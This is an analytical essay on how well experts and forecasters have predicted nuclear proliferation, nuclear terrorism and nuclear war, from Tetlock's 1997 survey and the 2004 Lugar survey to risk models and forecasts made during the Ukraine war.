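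Expertise made no difference on border changes, and commentators offered several reasons for the contrast with nuclear proliferation. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, argues that proliferation is more technical, so a well-read outsider will misread news about a weapons program and overestimate how easy a bomb is to build, whereas a border dispute takes less special knowledge to follow. This fits the non-experts' higher figures for Iraq and Saudi Arabia, but not their figures for India, Pakistan and North Korea, which were lower than the experts'. Etel Solingen suspected that the generalists relied on a theory that every insecure state eventually wants its own deterrent, much as Kennedy did when he feared there would be 25 nuclear powers. That theory also fits those three countries poorly. A simpler explanation is that people who knew less gave answers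 closer to the middle, which fits every case in the table except Iran.

Daniel Treisman's account better explains the contrast between nuclear proliferation and border changes. He argued that expertise helps when an event's causes are regular but not obvious to everyone. A state needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for too many unrelated reasons for a specialist to do the same.

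Tetlock and colleagues compared the groups on 126 combinations of country, year and window, and found that chance would very rarely produce a lead as large as the experts'. The lead is less certain than that implies, because the windows overlap, most of the countries appear twice, and all the positive outcomes come from only three events. Two of those events were hardly independent, since Pakistan tested within weeks of India. According to the reply to the commentators, a government acting on every expert five-year forecast of 30% or more would have caught 82% of the five-year proliferation events. Only one such event occurred, Pakistan's tests after the 1997 survey, so the 82% means that nine of eleven experts had given Pakistan at least 30%.

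Skeptics can also say that the experts gained points on easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the experts still lead when only hard cases are counted. Their narrowest list of hard cases contains just the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, so any group that gave higher probabilities would score better on it. The wider lists, which add Iran and then Iraq, Syria and Libya, are a fairer test, and the experts led on those too. Their reply does not settle whether the result was due to chance.

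More basically, Poast doubts that yes-or-no questions can capture the conditional forecasts that good theories give. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead. Poast considers the forecast rather accurate, but it would be safer to call it untested. Poast's point does apply to the Cold War warnings, which newspapers came to repeat without their conditions.

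### The chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon

Only the 1997 group answered the question about nuclear use. The table converts each group's average into an annual rate.

| Window | Experts | Per year | Non-experts | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.51% | 13% | 1.38% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.47% | 18% | 0.79% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.68% | 30% | 0.71% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.51% | 42% | 0.54% |

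The experts' forecasts imply a 0.5% to 0.7% chance of nuclear use per year, depending on the time window. The non-experts' implied annual chance falls from 1.4% over ten years to 0.5% over a century. Compounded over a century, their ten-year rate gives a 75% chance of nuclear use, but they forecast 42%. The experts' ten-year rate compounds to 40%, which matches their forecast.

Psychologists have often found that people underestimate how fast risk accumulates, and Tetlock and colleagues looked for this error in the proliferation and border forecasts. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in five years, and expects the danger to stay constant, should give it 19% in ten years and 41% in 25. On average, forecasters raised their estimates by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by 8 points between 10 and 25. Their answers were closer to compounding the yearly risks than to adding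 them. But most of those who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too slowly, as if they were anchored to their first answer. The proliferation experts came closest to compounding correctly.

A falling rate is not necessarily a mistake, since anyone who shared Schelling's view of the nuclear taboo would expect the annual risk to decline. Averaging can also produce a falling rate. If a quarter of a group thinks the risk is 5% a year, the rest think it is 0.2%, and everyone compounds correctly, the group's average forecast implies a risk of 1.2% a year over a decade but only 0.5% a year over a century, because the pessimists' probabilities level off near 100%. The non-experts' forecasts for the next ten years varied widely (with a standard deviation of 17 points, against 5 for the experts), so averaging probably explains some of the fall in their rate.

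The experts' steadiness is also somewhat suspect. None of them could have answered 5% for the next ten years, because the scale had no option between zero and 10%. Their answers averaged 5% with a small spread, so if all eleven answered, five or six chose 10% and the others chose zero. Those zeros could have meant anything from "impossible" to "nearly 5%". With eleven experts and 23 non-experts, only the ten-year difference between the groups is statistically significant.

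Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the experts' lower figures scored better. But this outcome provides almost no evidence about how great the danger was. The experts had given it an 89% chance and the non-experts 82%, a likelihood ratio of 1.09. An observer who started with even odds between the two groups' 25-year figures would move to only 52% in favor of the experts' figure.

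The 1997 questionnaire also included questions about the Cold War, and the answers correlated strongly with forecasts of nuclear use. People who thought deterrence was fragile counted more occasions on which the superpowers had come very close to war, and gave higher probabilities of future nuclear use. The correlation between seeing deterrence as robust and expecting nuclear use was −0.55 over ten years and −0.77 over a hundred. People who thought deterrence was robust also scored better, but this was inevitable because they had given lower probabilities and no nuclear use had occurred by the time of scoring.

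Accurate forecasts of which countries would get nuclear weapons can't show whether the longer-range estimates are right either. The two groups' estimates for 50 and 100 years are almost identical, so giving the experts more weight would hardly change the combined estimate. Forecasters' views of proliferation risk also had no clear connection with their views of nuclear use. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) concede that training and selecting forecasters should help less as events become rarer, but neither they nor their critics know how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

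### If history had gone differently

Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as if some events had turned out differently. They asked colleagues which proliferation outcomes between 1997 and 2022 could reasonably have gone the other way, and the only candidate was a nuclear-armed Iran. Counting Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the experts' lead, because they had given it a higher probability than the non-experts had. Adding Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya made everyone's scores much worse and reduced the experts' lead, but they stayed ahead. Iran remains the most plausible of these alternatives, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) shows that whether it would acquire nuclear weapons was still an open question in November 2026, four years after the last forecasting window closed.

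Nuclear use was a different matter. The scores below average the 10-year and 25-year forecasts.

| Outcome | Score | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use by 2022 (actual) | Brier | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| No use by 2022 (actual) | Log | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Use between 1997 and 2007 | Brier | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Use between 1997 and 2007 | Log | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| Use between 2007 and 2022 | Brier | 0.40 | 0.37 |
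| Use between 2007 and 2022 | Log | 1.45 | 1.29 |

If somebody had used a nuclear weapon, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts under either rule. An early use would have hurt their scores more because it would have made both forecasts wrong, while a use after 2007 would have left the ten-year forecast correct. As Tetlock and colleagues say, this is a matter of logic and needs no further study. Experts who think a disaster is less likely than non-experts do will score worse if it happens.

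For extreme events they therefore recommend the log score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. The same group wins under both rules in each of the three histories, but the choice of rule changes how heavily a forecaster who thought catastrophe unlikely can be penalized. If the only possibilities had been peace until 2022 and an early use, the Brier scores in the table would have given the non-experts the better expected result only if the chance of early use was above roughly 30%. With the log scores, the threshold drops to about 17%. Both thresholds are higher than either group's average forecast, mainly because the non-experts disagreed so widely and scoring people individually penalizes outliers.

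The log score suits the 1997 data poorly because about half the experts followed the instructions and answered zero for the first ten years, and a wrong zero scores infinity. Tetlock and colleagues replaced every zero with 1%, which caps the penalty at 4.6. The experts' score of 3.21 depends heavily on that choice, because using 0.1% would have raised the penalty for each wrong zero to 6.9. For future studies, Tetlock and colleagues recommend dropping the scale and asking by what date an event becomes 25%, 50% or 75% likely, so that forecasters can express risks far below one in ten.

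Even with a better scale, the forecasts could be scored against only one stretch of history. Tetlock and colleagues note that the true risk of nuclear war in these years could have been 5% a year, in which case the world was lucky, or it could have been a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of no nuclear war from 1997 to 2022 would have been 28%.

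## The Lugar survey and forecasts of nuclear terrorism

The experts Tetlock questioned in 1997 gave a 5% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years. In 2004, three years after the September 11 attacks, a larger group of specialists answered a similar question for Senator Richard Lugar. Their average estimate was 29%, and almost four-fifths of them thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack.

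Lugar, an Indiana Republican, chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In 1991 he and Senator Sam Nunn had founded the program through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons. The survey was meant to win more attention for such work.

### Who answered, and what they said

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reports that the senator's office sent 132 questionnaires in late 2004 and early 2005, hoped for 50 replies and received 85. Lugar described the recipients as people "whose opinions I value and respect". They came from the political right and left, and several dozen lived abroad. He left out officials serving in the Bush administration. Participants included Nunn, former CIA director James Woolsey, General Norman Schwarzkopf, and the physicist and disarmament campaigner Joseph Rotblat. The report lists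 the participants' names but doesn't show who gave which answer.

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) draws on an interview with Dan Diller, who helped organize the survey. Diller described it as a kind of hearing of "elites" known to the senator and staff, and Lugar personally telephoned some of them to encourage a reply. The 64% response rate was good, but the answers can't be generalized beyond the people Lugar chose. Lugar acknowledged this, writing that the study was "not meant to be a scientific poll of the entire national security community".

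The main questions asked for the probability of four kinds of attack. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

| Event | 5 years, median | 5 years, mean | 10 years, median | 10 years, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
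| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Terrorist dirty bomb affecting a major portion of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The ten-year median for a chemical attack, 15%, is probably a mistake. It is the same as the five-year median, though the risk should be higher over a longer period. By Booker and colleagues' reading of the survey's bar chart, only 35 of the 80 people who answered the ten-year question gave less than 20%. If that reading is right, the median must have been at least 20%.

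The five-year and ten-year estimates for a nuclear attack are consistent with each other. At a constant rate, a 16.4% chance in five years compounds to 30% in ten, close to the group's mean of 29.2%. For the other three kinds of attack, the ten-year means are lower than compounding would give, the same error that Tetlock and colleagues found in many of their forecasters.

### How the numbers became headlines

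Lugar also put the combined risk of an attack with some weapon of mass destruction at "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. He didn't show the calculation, and he warned against simply compounding the four risks, because they are not independent.

Booker and colleagues could not get 50% and 70% from any combination of the medians or means. They suggest that someone may have judged the figures by eye, from where the pooled bar charts drop off. A simpler possibility is that someone compounded the four medians as if the risks were independent. That gives 48% over five years and 67% over ten (or 69% if the chemical median should have been 20%), which round up to Lugar's numbers. The means would have given 61% and 80%. Compounding would also fit the words "as high as", because if the same conditions make several kinds of attack more likely, attacks tend to cluster, and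 the chance of at least one is lower than compounding suggests.

Reporters dropped both the "as much as" and the warning. CBS News' *Experts Warn Of Future WMD Attack* opened by reporting that arms experts saw a "70 percent risk" of an attack within ten years. Other writers changed what the figures referred to, as Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) document in an appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, announced a "70 Percent Chance of a Nuclear Terrorist Act", although the 70% also covered attacks with dirty bombs or chemical weapons. A paper on terror warnings reported the 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world as the chance of one on the United States. A post by the Homeland Security Digital Library reported a 30 to 40 percent *increase* in the likelihood of other attacks.

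The 29.2% figure stayed in use the longest. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents from 2005 to mid-2023 that cite the survey, and 51 of them use the question about a nuclear attack within ten years. They classed 105 of the 119 as accepting the results, including 15 that raised doubts but still used the figures. Only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. Diller told them that the organizers had stressed the percentages because they expected these to get the most press, though they thought the written answers on policy were more informative.

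Scouras considers the spread of answers the most striking feature of the survey. Answers to the ten-year nuclear question ran from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 26 points, so the mean of 29% doesn't summarize a shared view. It also depended heavily on a few answers. Four of the 79 respondents said 100%, which contributed 5 of the 29 points. Thirteen answered between 50% and 59%, compared with one in each of the neighboring ranges, and contributed at least 8 more. Many of the thirteen probably wrote 50%, a figure people often give to mean that they don't know.

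Lugar's staff did not collect these respondents' reasons, assumptions or ranges of uncertainty, so nobody can tell what they meant by their answers. Scouras adds that the group had long experience in fields such as diplomacy, military affairs, arms inspection and intelligence gathering, but that arguably no single member had all the expertise the questions called for. The members were never brought together during the survey to pool what they knew. Booker and colleagues estimated individual answers from the bar charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of the forecast period explained only 8% of the variation. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the respondents.

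### What happened by 2015 and 2025

Nobody carried out a nuclear attack in the ten years after the survey. The median forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.04, and the mean forecast has a score of 0.09. The respondents' individual scores averaged about 0.15, which is worse than either, because squaring gives the highest answers the most weight. The four respondents who answered 100% receive an infinite penalty under log scoring.

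The four five-year medians, compounded, left a 52% chance of no attack of any kind, so a quiet five years was about what they implied. Michael Krepon, one of the respondents, therefore asked too much of the estimates when he wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (December 2009) that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for them to have been valid. Booker and colleagues are too harsh for a similar reason when they call the respondents poor predictors. They also test the five-year forecasts against later five-year periods, which the respondents had not been asked about. The quiet decade was only weak evidence against the ten-year nuclear forecasts. When Booker and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to combine those forecasts with the absence of an attack, the mean fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

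Booker and colleagues say that none of the four kinds of attack has occurred since 2005. That is clearly right for biological attacks and dirty bombs, but less clear for chemical attacks. Sarin gas killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, but the question asked about terrorists, and Western governments held the Syrian army responsible. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks loaded with chlorine. The bombs killed dozens of people and the gas sickened hundreds, though the explosions themselves caused most of the deaths. Under a strict reading of the question, these bombings don't count because the chemicals did not inflict "numerous fatalities". If they do count, the 70% forecast came true within three years.

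The respondents were much worse at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. Lugar asked how many nations without a working nuclear weapon would join the "nuclear weapons club".

| Window | Median | Mean | Respondents | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, to 2010 | 2 | 1.8 | 83 | 1 or 0 |
| 10 years, to 2015 | 4 | 4.0 | 77 | 1 or 0 |
| 20 years, to 2025 | 6 | 7.5 | 63 | 1 or 0 |

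The only candidate for a new nuclear state is North Korea, which first tested a weapon in October 2006. Whether it counts as new depends on what it had when the respondents answered. It had declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, but CBS News, reporting on the survey, listed it separately from the eight states that were known or understood to have them. The questionnaire did not define a working weapon, so some respondents may have counted North Korea as a future nuclear state and others as an existing one.

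The dispute hardly affects the result. Only 8 of the 77 people who answered the ten-year question, and 3 of the 63 who answered the twenty-year one, expected fewer than two new nuclear states. All the other forecasts were too high on either count, including one of 50. Tetlock's proliferation experts, who judged named countries one at a time, overshot by far less. Having to name countries may lower forecasts, because it is hard to think of a sixth likely candidate.

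Several critics attributed the overestimates to bias among experts. Krepon quoted the political scientist Richard Betts, who said that the people interested in proliferation are the ones inclined to worry about it. Carl Bialik argued in the Wall Street Journal in 2005 that arms experts are naturally biased toward overstating risks because a greater danger raises their prominence and funding. The counts of new nuclear states fit both explanations. But Tetlock had suspected the same bias and found that specialists raised fewer false alarms than generalists, so the bias can't be assumed.

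### Forecasts by individuals

Some of the best-known forecasts of nuclear terrorism came from individual experts. In the 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who also answered Lugar's questionnaire, called an attack inevitable on the world's current path but preventable at modest cost. After reviewers of the manuscript asked how likely an attack was in the near future, Allison added that one in the next decade was "more likely than not". Scouras lists this as a forecast of an attack on America. Allison recalls it in a 2018 article, also titled *Nuclear Terrorism*, as a forecast of an attack anywhere in the world, which is more likely to come true. Allison also bet colleagues $51 against $49 that an attack would happen before the end of 2014, and lost.

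According to Scouras, former Defense Secretary William Perry put the chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade at 50%, a figure that columnist Nicholas Kristof published in the New York Times in August 2004. David Albright, a nuclear proliferation specialist, put the chance at less than 1% in ten years. Scouras notes that such estimates tend to be near either 1% or 50%, which suggests that intuition about this danger is coarse.

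The highest figure came from Richard Garwin, the physicist who had sat on the Harvard-MIT panel in the 1970s. Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007) quotes his testimony to a House subcommittee that March, in which he put the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city at "maybe 20 percent per year". When a congressman asked for the number again, Garwin added that it could be 10%. Over ten years, 20% a year compounds to an 89% chance of at least one attack, and 10% a year to 65%. Jeffrey Lewis, who wrote the article, also worried about nuclear terrorism but would have put the risk ten times lower, because terrorists would struggle to obtain the material for a bomb.

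### Bunn's model and Mueller's

Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, tried to break the judgment into parts. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, starts with two terrorist groups able to attempt a nuclear attack, each with a 30% chance a year of making a serious effort to get a weapon or the material for one. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. A group can choose among four routes:

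| Route | Chance that an attempt takes it | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, so the group obtains a weapon or nuclear material in one attempt in five. Bunn then puts the chance that the group can turn it into a working bomb at 40%, and the chance that it delivers and detonates the bomb at 70%. Multiplying the three numbers gives a 5.6% chance of a detonation per attempt. With 0.6 attempts a year, the annual probability is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and the ten-year probability is 29%.

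That is also the mean from Lugar's survey. Bunn says the match is a coincidence, but a reader who sees both numbers could easily take one as confirmation of the other. The two estimates are also of different events, since Lugar's question included attacks by governments.

Bunn offered the inputs as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own, which can change the result a lot. He counted three to six known attempts to acquire a weapon or material over the previous fifteen years, which suggests that each group has a 10% to 20% chance of trying in a given year. The model uses 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With the lower rates, the ten-year risk is between 11% and 21%. Keeping the 30% rate but halving the chances of obtaining material and of building a bomb gives a ten-year risk of 8%.

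Bunn's model was meant mainly for comparing policies, but one of its published comparisons contains an error. In this example, better counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the remaining groups' chance of success per attempt by 40%. Bunn reports that the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 9.4%. However, the published calculation uses 2% as the new chance of success, when a 40% cut from 5.6% gives 3.4%. With the correct figure, the ten-year risk falls to 15%, so the policy halves the risk instead of cutting it to a third.

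Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, doubt that any such model can produce a meaningful probability. They point out that Bunn's figures for the black market rest on two groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and neither managed to buy nuclear material. They would use models only to find out where experts disagree. Their own summary gives annual probabilities from one in three billion to more than one in two, but the upper end is wrong because it is Allison's forecast for a whole decade, which works out at about 7% a year.

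The lower estimates come from John Mueller, the critic of Cold War alarms. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Mueller traces warnings of nuclear terrorism back to 1946, when J. Robert Oppenheimer said that three or four men could smuggle in the parts of a bomb and blow up New York. In 2008 Mueller put the chance that a given attempt would succeed at less than one in a million. According to Kwok's summary in a University of Ottawa paper, the argument builds on the work of the security analyst Michael Levi. Terrorists would have to complete about 20 steps, and failure at any of them would end the plot. A 50% chance of success at each of 20 steps gives about one in a million overall, while a one-in-three chance at each gives about one in 3.5 billion, close to the figure that Downes and Hobbs cite.

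Bunn and Mueller both multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, but their results per attempt differ by a factor of more than 50,000. Mueller includes more steps and treats them as independent. However, a group skilled enough to complete the first ten is probably better than average at the rest, and it can often retry a step or find a way around it. If each step had a 90% chance of success, Mueller's 20 steps would give an overall chance of 12%, twice Bunn's figure. Bunn, however, assigns a single 40% chance to designing, manufacturing and testing a bomb, which may obscure many ways to fail.

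### Twenty years without an attack

The table converts the forecasts to a common scale. The row for Mueller borrows Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year.

| Forecast | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Garwin, 2007 | 10% to 20% | 65% to 89% |
| Allison, 2004 | 6.9% | 51% |
| Perry, 2004 | 6.7% | 50% |
| Bunn, 2006 | 3.4% | 29% |
| Lugar survey, mean | 3.4% | 29% |
| Lugar survey, median | 2.2% | 20% |
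| Albright, 2005 | Under 0.1% | Under 1% |
| Mueller, 2008 | Under 1 in a million | Under 6 in a million |

No terrorist had set off a nuclear bomb by 2025. At Garwin's estimate of 20% a year, the chance of 18 years without such an explosion was less than 2%, so the record all but rules out 20% as a constant rate. The record is weaker evidence against the 10% a year that Garwin also mentioned, because the chance would then have been 15%.

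Allison argued in 2018 that one decade without an attack proved very little, just as one toss of tails proves little about a coin weighted 51% toward heads. Allison wrote that it would take a lifetime of such decades to show that the estimate was wrong. Allison then made a second forecast, putting the odds of an attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher. No attack occurred in that period either. Two decades without an attack had a 24% chance on Allison's figures and at least a 98% chance on Albright's. An observer who began with even odds between the two should now be about 80% confident in Albright's. That is well short of proof, but it is stronger evidence than Allison's coin comparison implies.

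Allison could also point out that the first forecast applied only if governments did not do much more to prevent an attack. They did a good deal. The number of countries holding material fit for a bomb fell from 38 in 2009 to 24 in 2016, and the United States and its allies killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. Whether a forecast should get credit for helping to prevent what it predicted is a wider question, but this defense doesn't apply to the second forecast, because Allison made it after reviewing these measures. Allison also conceded that passion might have turned analysis into advocacy, and that it did not much matter whether the odds were 51% or 15%.

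The years without an attack don't show whether Bunn or Mueller is right. At Bunn's annual rate, there was an even chance of going twenty years without one. Failed attempts would be more informative, but few are known. If one attempt in five obtains nuclear material, as Bunn assumed, the chance that the three to six known attempts would all fail is between 26% and 51%. It would take 14 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

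## Models and forecasting panels on nuclear war since 2008

Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate for nuclear war between states, 0.02% to 0.5% a year, likewise multiplies the rate of crises by the chance that a crisis leads to war.

### Hellman's chain

Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a crisis like the one over Cuba, and only one of them did. The first two inputs, 3/50 and 1/3, therefore multiply to 1/50, or 2% a year. The number of initiating events cancels out, so ten such events and one crisis would have given the same result. The historical half of the chain thus rests on a single observation, and Hellman's range leaves out the resulting uncertainty. One crisis in 50 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 0.05% to 11% a year.

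The other two inputs are judgments. Together they give a crisis a 1% to 25% chance of ending in full-scale war. The low end matches Bundy's estimate of 1 in 100 for the Cuban missile crisis, and the high end is somewhat below Kennedy's estimate of 1 in 3.

The chain covers only one route to war, so the total risk should be higher. *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) cites another of Hellman's figures, a chance of at least 10% that a child born today will die early in a nuclear war. A 10% chance over an 80-year life works out to about 0.13% a year, well inside the range.

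### A fault tree for false alarms

In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used a fault tree to model inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which one state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. For this to happen, a warning system has to produce a false alarm, the people on duty have to fail to dismiss it in the few minutes available, and a leader has to decide to launch. The tree has a branch for each country because either could make the mistake. If, purely for illustration, each country had one serious false alarm every ten years and its leaders launched after one such alarm in a hundred, the annual rate of inadvertent war would be 2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.2%.

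The alarm rate has some data behind it, mainly American records from 1978 to 1983. In the 1980s Michael Wallace and two colleagues used those records to estimate a roughly 50% chance of inadvertent war during a 30-day crisis. But no leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so the last step is guesswork, which largely explains why the published interval runs from 0.001% to 7% a year. (Graves gives a lower end ten times smaller.)

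### Lundgren's 61%

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, tried to add up the risk from several routes to nuclear war and reached the highest central estimate of the group, a 60.9% chance of war in the 66 years after 1945. Since no war occurred, the figure has to mean something like how often one would occur if the period were rerun many times. Lundgren started with a prior belief about each uncertain quantity and used Bayes' theorem to update it with the historical record, including the absence of war.

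| Route | Main evidence | Main judgment | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| International crisis | Cuba, plus other crises that together carried equal risk | Average of Kennedy's and Bundy's odds, 21.3%, as the starting point for Cuba | 13.4% |
| False alarm or other mishap | Dozens of mishaps, one of them mistaken for an attack | 10% starting chance that a standard mishap is mistaken for an attack | 44.1% |
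| Conventional world war | None in 66 years; nine in 1495–1945 | 65% chance that such a war turns nuclear | 19.2% |

The chances of escaping each route multiply to 39%, which leaves a 61% risk of nuclear war. Lundgren assigned all of this risk to the 44 years of the Cold War, an average of 2.1% a year. Spread over all 66 years, it averages 1.4% a year.

The largest component, the mishaps, depends on how Lundgren classified one incident in 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer in a warning bunker near Moscow, saw five American missiles on the system and correctly reported a false alarm, though he had no hard evidence. Lundgren counted this as a mistake by the Soviet command system because its procedures called for reporting an attack, but one could as easily count Petrov as a safeguard that worked. The incident is the only such mistake in the data. For the mishaps that actually occurred,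 the chance of war is 34.9% with the incident and 14.6% without it.

The first row is also flawed because it averages Kennedy's odds of war with Bundy's odds of nuclear war. When Lundgren halved or doubled all ten main assumptions, the total ranged from 16.4% to 94.7%. Lundgren insisted that this range did not justify picking a favorite number, but it does make "more than 50%" a weak finding.

### Fourteen scenarios and no total

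*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) presents the most complete model but does not estimate the probability. The model has 14 scenarios in two main branches. In one, a state knowingly strikes first after a crisis or conventional war escalates. In the other, a state strikes first believing it is retaliating, perhaps because of a technical fault, a military exercise that looked like an attack, or a terrorist bomb that it blamed on an enemy.

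Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War. To turn the list into a probability, they would have needed to know how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many incidents came very close, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since 1945 had. Even in the B-59 incident, the submarine was never close to firing by one account. Baum and colleagues concluded that any estimate of the total probability would involve a lot of guesswork and would probably be badly wrong.

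Graves answered a similar objection by arguing that refusing to speculate amounts in practice to treating the probability as negligible. That is a fair point about policy, but Graves's own estimate is a good example of what Baum and colleagues feared. Graves uses two incidents, Cuba and the 1983 false alarm, to estimate one dangerous event every 57 years, and gives each event about a 44% chance of causing a nuclear war. Graves reports an 11% risk over 40 years, but compounding those two inputs over that period gives about 27%.

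The list of incidents can at least put an upper limit on the average risk per incident. If the 59 incidents since 1945 had each carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 5%. At 1% each, it would have been 55%. The average risk was therefore probably below 5%, though a few incidents could have been much more dangerous.

### What 81 years rule out

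The same reasoning applies to annual rates. If the chance of nuclear use had been a constant h every year, the chance of 81 years without it, from 1945 to 2026, would be (1 − h)^81. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) = 3.6%.

A constant rate above 3.6% a year is therefore ruled out at 95% confidence. Counting from the first Soviet test in 1949, when a war between two nuclear powers first became possible, raises the limit to 3.8%.

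| Estimate | Per year | Chance of 81 years without the event |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, upper end | 7% | 0.3% |
| Lundgren, spread over 66 years | 1.4% | 32% |
| Hellman, upper end | 0.5% | 67% |
| Hellman, lower end | 0.02% | 98% |
| Barrett and colleagues, lower end | 0.001% | 99.9% |

Only the 7% annual estimate is inconsistent with the historical record. Graves points out that a constant 7% annual risk would have made war 99% likely within 70 years. But Barrett and colleagues never claimed that the rate had been 7% every year; that figure was the top of their uncertainty range. The remaining estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and the record provides little basis for choosing among them.

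The limit also applies only to constant rates. Suppose the risk had been 10% a year for the 20 most dangerous years of the Cold War and 1% a year in the other 61. The chance of no nuclear use would have been 6.6%, so even this history narrowly passes the test.

### Forecasts after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and put its nuclear forces on higher alert three days later. For the first time, experienced forecasters published estimates of the probability of nuclear use while a crisis was under way, over periods short enough that the estimates could soon be checked.

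In March 2022, Samotsvety, a group that had won several forecasting competitions, combined eight forecasters' estimates of the probability that someone who stayed in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. Leaving out the highest and lowest answers, the group arrived at 24 in a million. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that the full set of answers spanned seven orders of magnitude, from about 1 in 20 billion to 1 in 5,000. Samotsvety's own summary gives a range of about six.

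J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist at the think tank New America, answered with a forecast about 15 times higher.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, an informed resident has not got out | 25% | 70% |
| If so, the resident dies | 78% | 78% |
| All four | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

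Scoblic and the forecasters hardly disagreed about whether a nuclear war would start. Most of the gap between their estimates comes from the second and third steps, which both depend on whether leaders could stop a nuclear war once it had begun. Scoblic objected that strategists had argued about this since the early Cold War with almost no data, and that 18% was far too confident. The forecasters replied that the answer to a hard question doesn't have to be near 50%, since both sides would badly want to avoid losing London and Moscow. They also said that their readers would leave early.

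Part of the dispute was about how to average estimates. Both sides referred to a 2019 analysis by Luisa Rodriguez, who had averaged existing estimates of the probability of a US-Russian nuclear exchange and got 0.38% a year. The forecasters preferred the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to high estimates and lowered the result to 0.13%. Scoblic accepted the correction but remained wary of the whole exercise. He quoted James Acton, a nuclear weapons scholar who could not estimate the probability of nuclear use even to the nearest order of magnitude.

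No nuclear strike hit London that month, but this is almost no evidence about which of the eight forecasters was right. Even between the highest and lowest forecasts, the likelihood ratio is about 1.0002.

Forecasts of smaller events are more informative. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the median answers of 13 professional forecasters to eight questions about the rest of that year. Forecasts rose in the autumn, as Russia lost ground and annexed Ukrainian territory. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine at 5.3% within a month and 16% within a year. A crowd of 129 forecasters put the probability at 7.7% on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022). None of the events happened within the forecast periods.

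| Forecast | Window | Probability | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: full-scale US-Russian exchange | To end of 2022 | 0.35% | 0.00001 | 0.004 |
| Metaculus: Russian weapon kills someone outside Russia | To end of 2022 | 2% | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Metaculus: any Russian detonation, tests included | To end of 2022 | 11% | 0.012 | 0.12 |
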